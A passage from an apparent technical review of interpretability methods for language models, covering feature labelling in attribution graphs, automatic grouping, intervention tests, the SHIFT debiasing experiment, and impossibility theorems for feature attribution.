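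In one case, a feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, based on what came next in the example texts. The grid showed that it actually detected the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. If the feature accepts either order, it is active on 200 of the 10,000 problems, whereas a feature for sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000.

The mistake matters because it hides a step of the computation. A feature that reads the two numbers directly has a pre-activation of the form g(a) + h(b), so

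pre(1, 4) + pre(2, 3) = pre(1, 3) + pre(2, 4)

since both sides add up g(1), g(2), h(3) and h(4). Take a threshold of zero. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither of those equals 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, before a later feature can represent "the sum ends in 5". With the wrong label, a diagram would appear to show the model getting the last digit in one step.

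Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features for rough sums at different scales. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or those inputs were just common in the dataset. They expect labels to be worse for something like refusal, which has dozens of gradations and for which nobody can draw a complete grid.

### Automatic labels and groups

Labelling and grouping the features of one attribution graph can take a researcher one or two hours, so several research teams have tried to automate it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini. The model describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops supernodes. This costs 5 to 60 cents per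 graph.

They compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using a language model as the judge. In the feature test, the judge reads a description of a group and picks, from ten feature descriptions, the one that belongs to a member of the group. In the text test, it picks the five texts out of ten that activate a member of the group.

| Grouping | Feature test | Text test |
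|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups' lead on the feature test is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing feature descriptions and the test checks whether the descriptions in a group are similar. People may group features for other reasons, such as their connections in the graph. On the text test, which relies less on the descriptions, automatic and human-made groups score about the same. Neither test would detect the addition mistake if every feature in a group had the same wrong description.

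On 97 of 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country. GPT-5 mini also received the prompt and Gemma's most likely answers, so it could have inferred from these which group should exist. But Patel and colleagues found that setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling them raised it, even on questions that Gemma initially got wrong. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

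Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by how they respond to a handful of new prompts written to test them. On these prompts, one feature is active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so they label it "Say (capital)". An analyst who saw only the Dallas prompt, where the feature is most active on "is", might take it for a detector of that word.

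To test the labels, they try to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppress the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin, amplify the corresponding groups for a Californian city, California and Sacramento, and check whether the model now answers "Sacramento". Over 2,450 pairs of states, the swap worked 72.8 percent of the time. It worked 0.7 percent of the time with random features from the same layers, and 4.2 percent with the highest-influence features, chosen so that their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. So an analyst who picked the darkest nodes without regard to their labels would rarely have managed the swap.

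With Austin as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 other states and the human groups for 38, a difference too small to show which is better. The automatic groups' results varied a lot between subjects. They succeeded on 77.8 percent of pairs for book authors, 41.7 percent for company founders and 18.9 percent for painters' first names.

These swaps are better evidence for the labels than for the route. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the swap as a success if any combination produced the target. Amplifying the "Sacramento" features alone might make the model output "Sacramento" without any reasoning about states. To test the route, we would want the success rate when only the state groups change.

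### Generic nodes and the choice of contrast

Even a correctly labelled node may not belong in the explanation the reader wants. In a graph for "36+59=", the features that detect a maths problem help produce "95", but they would help produce "94" just as much. Like the acronym features, they would not count as important if the patch input were "36+58=", but they would if it were ordinary prose. The analyst must first decide whether to explain why the model answered "95" rather than "94" or why it answered "95" rather than a word.

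People who draw attribution graphs often decide which features to leave out when they edit the diagram. Patel and colleagues instruct GPT-5 mini to leave grammatical features ungrouped, along with any others that have no clear connection to the prompt's meaning. In Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt, the automatic method groups 458 of 1,182 features, while the human version groups only 21. The resulting diagrams are easier to read, but the model may need the omitted features to answer.

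Ameisen and colleagues suggest the more principled rule of comparing a family of prompts and ignoring the features active on all of them. This could remove features that matter to the answer. Every question about state capitals activates features for "capital", yet without them the model might answer "Texas".

In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to whole paths in GPT-2 small. They study skills such as induction, and note that a circuit found on real text also includes paths for other skills the text needs. For each text they make two altered versions. One keeps the background but removes the skill, and the other keeps only the last token, to catch habits such as following "Francis" with "Bacon". A path's score is the share of samples in which it appears in the original text's circuit but in neither altered version's circuit. If a path appears in 80 of 100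 original circuits, and 50 of those samples also have it in an altered version's circuit, it scores 0.30.

Removing the roughly 500 paths for a skill stopped the model from giving its original answer on almost all samples, while removing 500 random paths had far less effect. But the selected paths can't reproduce the answer alone, because the answer also depends on the background. The rule also penalises any path that the skill shares with ordinary text.

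A node can also be important without carrying any information about the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses such cases under the name of suppressor variables. Suppose one feature measures signal + noise, another measures only the noise, and the model subtracts the second from the first:

output = (signal + noise) − noise = signal

The noise feature has no statistical association with the right answer, but removing it would damage the output, so it should get a high score. A reader who took the feature as evidence for the answer would misunderstand what it does. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation both give non-zero scores to features like this.

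### Testing the route by intervention

Suppose an attribution graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which makes a token more likely. The analyst suppresses A in the original model and measures B, C and the token's probability. With attention frozen, B will almost certainly fall, so the analyst learns more from whether C and the token's probability also fall. Those changes depend on how the original model's MLPs respond.

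The experiment must allow this response to occur. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its effect at each one could count the same change twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs once and hold them fixed over a range of layers. If they intervene on layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may change, but the fixed outputs overwrite its effects on the MLPs in layers 4 and 5. C's response can test the graph only if C reads from a layer after the range.

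In their experiments on 36 + 59, they tested a graph with one route that calculates the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for "6 plus 9", for sums ending in 5 and for the sum 95 all weakened, while those for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model answered "98". This fits the graph well, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given "92", because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered "91". The experiments support separate routes for the last digit and the size, but the graph wasn't enough to predict exactly what the model would do without one of its inputs.

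Two choices in these tests make success more likely. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value because setting it to zero isn't enough to change the answer. They also usually report the range of layers that gives the largest effect. A successful test confirms the direction of an effect but provides little information about its size. Fixing the strength and the layers in advance would make the test harder to pass.

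They also ran a broader comparison, which doesn't depend on choosing a promising mechanism. They made the same small change to the replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the activations changed in later layers. One layer on, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. This is what we would get if the predicted change had the right size but was about 37 degrees off:

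1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

Agreement then declined with every further layer. Errors in direction grew gradually, while errors in size grew much faster, possibly because the replacement model keeps the normalisation divisors fixed. Larger transcoders did slightly worse, even though they reconstruct activations better. A path between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than one that crosses most of the model.

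### A case where the scores guided a successful change

Marks and colleagues provide the best evidence that these scores can be useful. Using a method they call SHIFT, they removed 55 of the 67 features in the circuit of the gender-biased classifier of professors and nurses. They judged each feature's relevance from example texts, and tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

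In the table, "gender" is the share of answers that match the person's gender (professor for a man, nurse for a woman). A perfect classifier of professions would score 50 percent on this measure.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Without 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
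| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

We can work out how the classifier changed. Let p be its accuracy when gender suggests the right profession, and q its accuracy when gender suggests the wrong one. The groups are equal in size, so

profession accuracy = (p + q) / 2

gender accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2

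SHIFT lowered p from 99.3 to 92.5 percent and raised q from 24.5 to 84.5 percent. The classifier lost 6.8 points of accuracy on people who fit the pattern in its training data and gained 60 points on those who don't.

This shows that the scores identified features on which the classifier's use of gender depended, and that the features' labels were good enough to sort them. Marks and colleagues chose which features to remove without labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Choosing by judgement gave about the same profession accuracy as choosing with gender labels, and better accuracy on the worst group.

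The retraining results also suggest that the edited model had no other easy way to infer gender. The retraining data still contained only male professors and female nurses, so any remaining gender signal would have helped the classifier fit it, and we would expect gender accuracy to rise. Instead, it fell from 54.0 to 52.0 percent.

The result doesn't show that all 55 labels were right, because removing a few harmless features by mistake would hardly affect accuracy. The results table has no row for 55 features picked at random from the 67, which would show how much the labels added to the scores. The result doesn't test the shading either, because SHIFT used the scores to decide which 67 features to inspect and would have worked the same with those 67 in any order. SHIFT also didn't use the edges, so it provides no evidence about the route by which gender affected the answer.

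This was also a favourable case, because gender is easy to recognise in example texts and the model, Pythia-70M, is tiny. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes circuit discovery look easier than it is for an arbitrary task. SHIFT may work less well when nobody can name the unwanted signal.

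### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a large class of importance scores. They studied scores for a model's inputs, and the theorem has three assumptions:

- The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline.
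- The scores are linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two.
- The model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, are complete and linear. By the theorem, methods with these two properties can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves.

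An example with one feature shows why. Let its activation a be 1 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input, and consider two possible models:

model P: m = a

model Q: m = 4a up to a = 0.5, and m = 3 − 2a after that

In both models, the metric m is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the patch input, so the indirect effect and the integrated gradients score are both −1. Amplifying the feature by 10 percent would raise m to 1.1 in P but lower it to 0.8 in Q. Because the scores are the same for both models, an engineer can't tell from them alone whether amplifying the feature would raise the metric.

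The same problem can also occur in larger models because integrated gradients is linear. The difference between Q and P is zero at both a = 0 and a = 1, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero. Adding this difference to a model with thousands of other features would therefore change none of the scores, although the model would respond differently to a small increase in a.

How far the theorem applies to circuit scores depends on the score and the question. If only one node moves along the path, integrated gradients is complete and linear, so the example applies directly. It also applies to exact activation patching. Both methods still correctly measure the effect of replacing the clean value with the patch value, but the theorem is an objection to using the same score to predict the effect of doubling a feature or slightly reducing it.

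Ordinary attribution patching isn't complete, because attributions computed from a gradient at one point needn't add up to the full change in the metric. The theorem as stated doesn't cover it, but it has the saturation problem instead. The theorem also doesn't cover influence in an attribution graph, which isn't linear because the calculation takes absolute values and divides by their sum. Direct edges in the graph avoid the underlying problem, because the target's pre-activation is a linear function of the source in the replacement model, so a function like Q can't occur there. It can occur in the original model, which is another reason to test the graph's predictions by intervention.

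The theorem is also about what scores can guarantee, so it doesn't show that they are usually uninformative. It is compatible with the success of SHIFT, where Marks and colleagues tested the edited classifier on balanced data rather than relying on the scores alone. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found the problem in neural networks on real data, so it isn't confined to invented functions.

Their remedy is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. They prove that simple repeated evaluations can do better than SHAP and integrated gradients. In the example, the engineer could answer the question by running the model once with the feature's activation set to 1.1.
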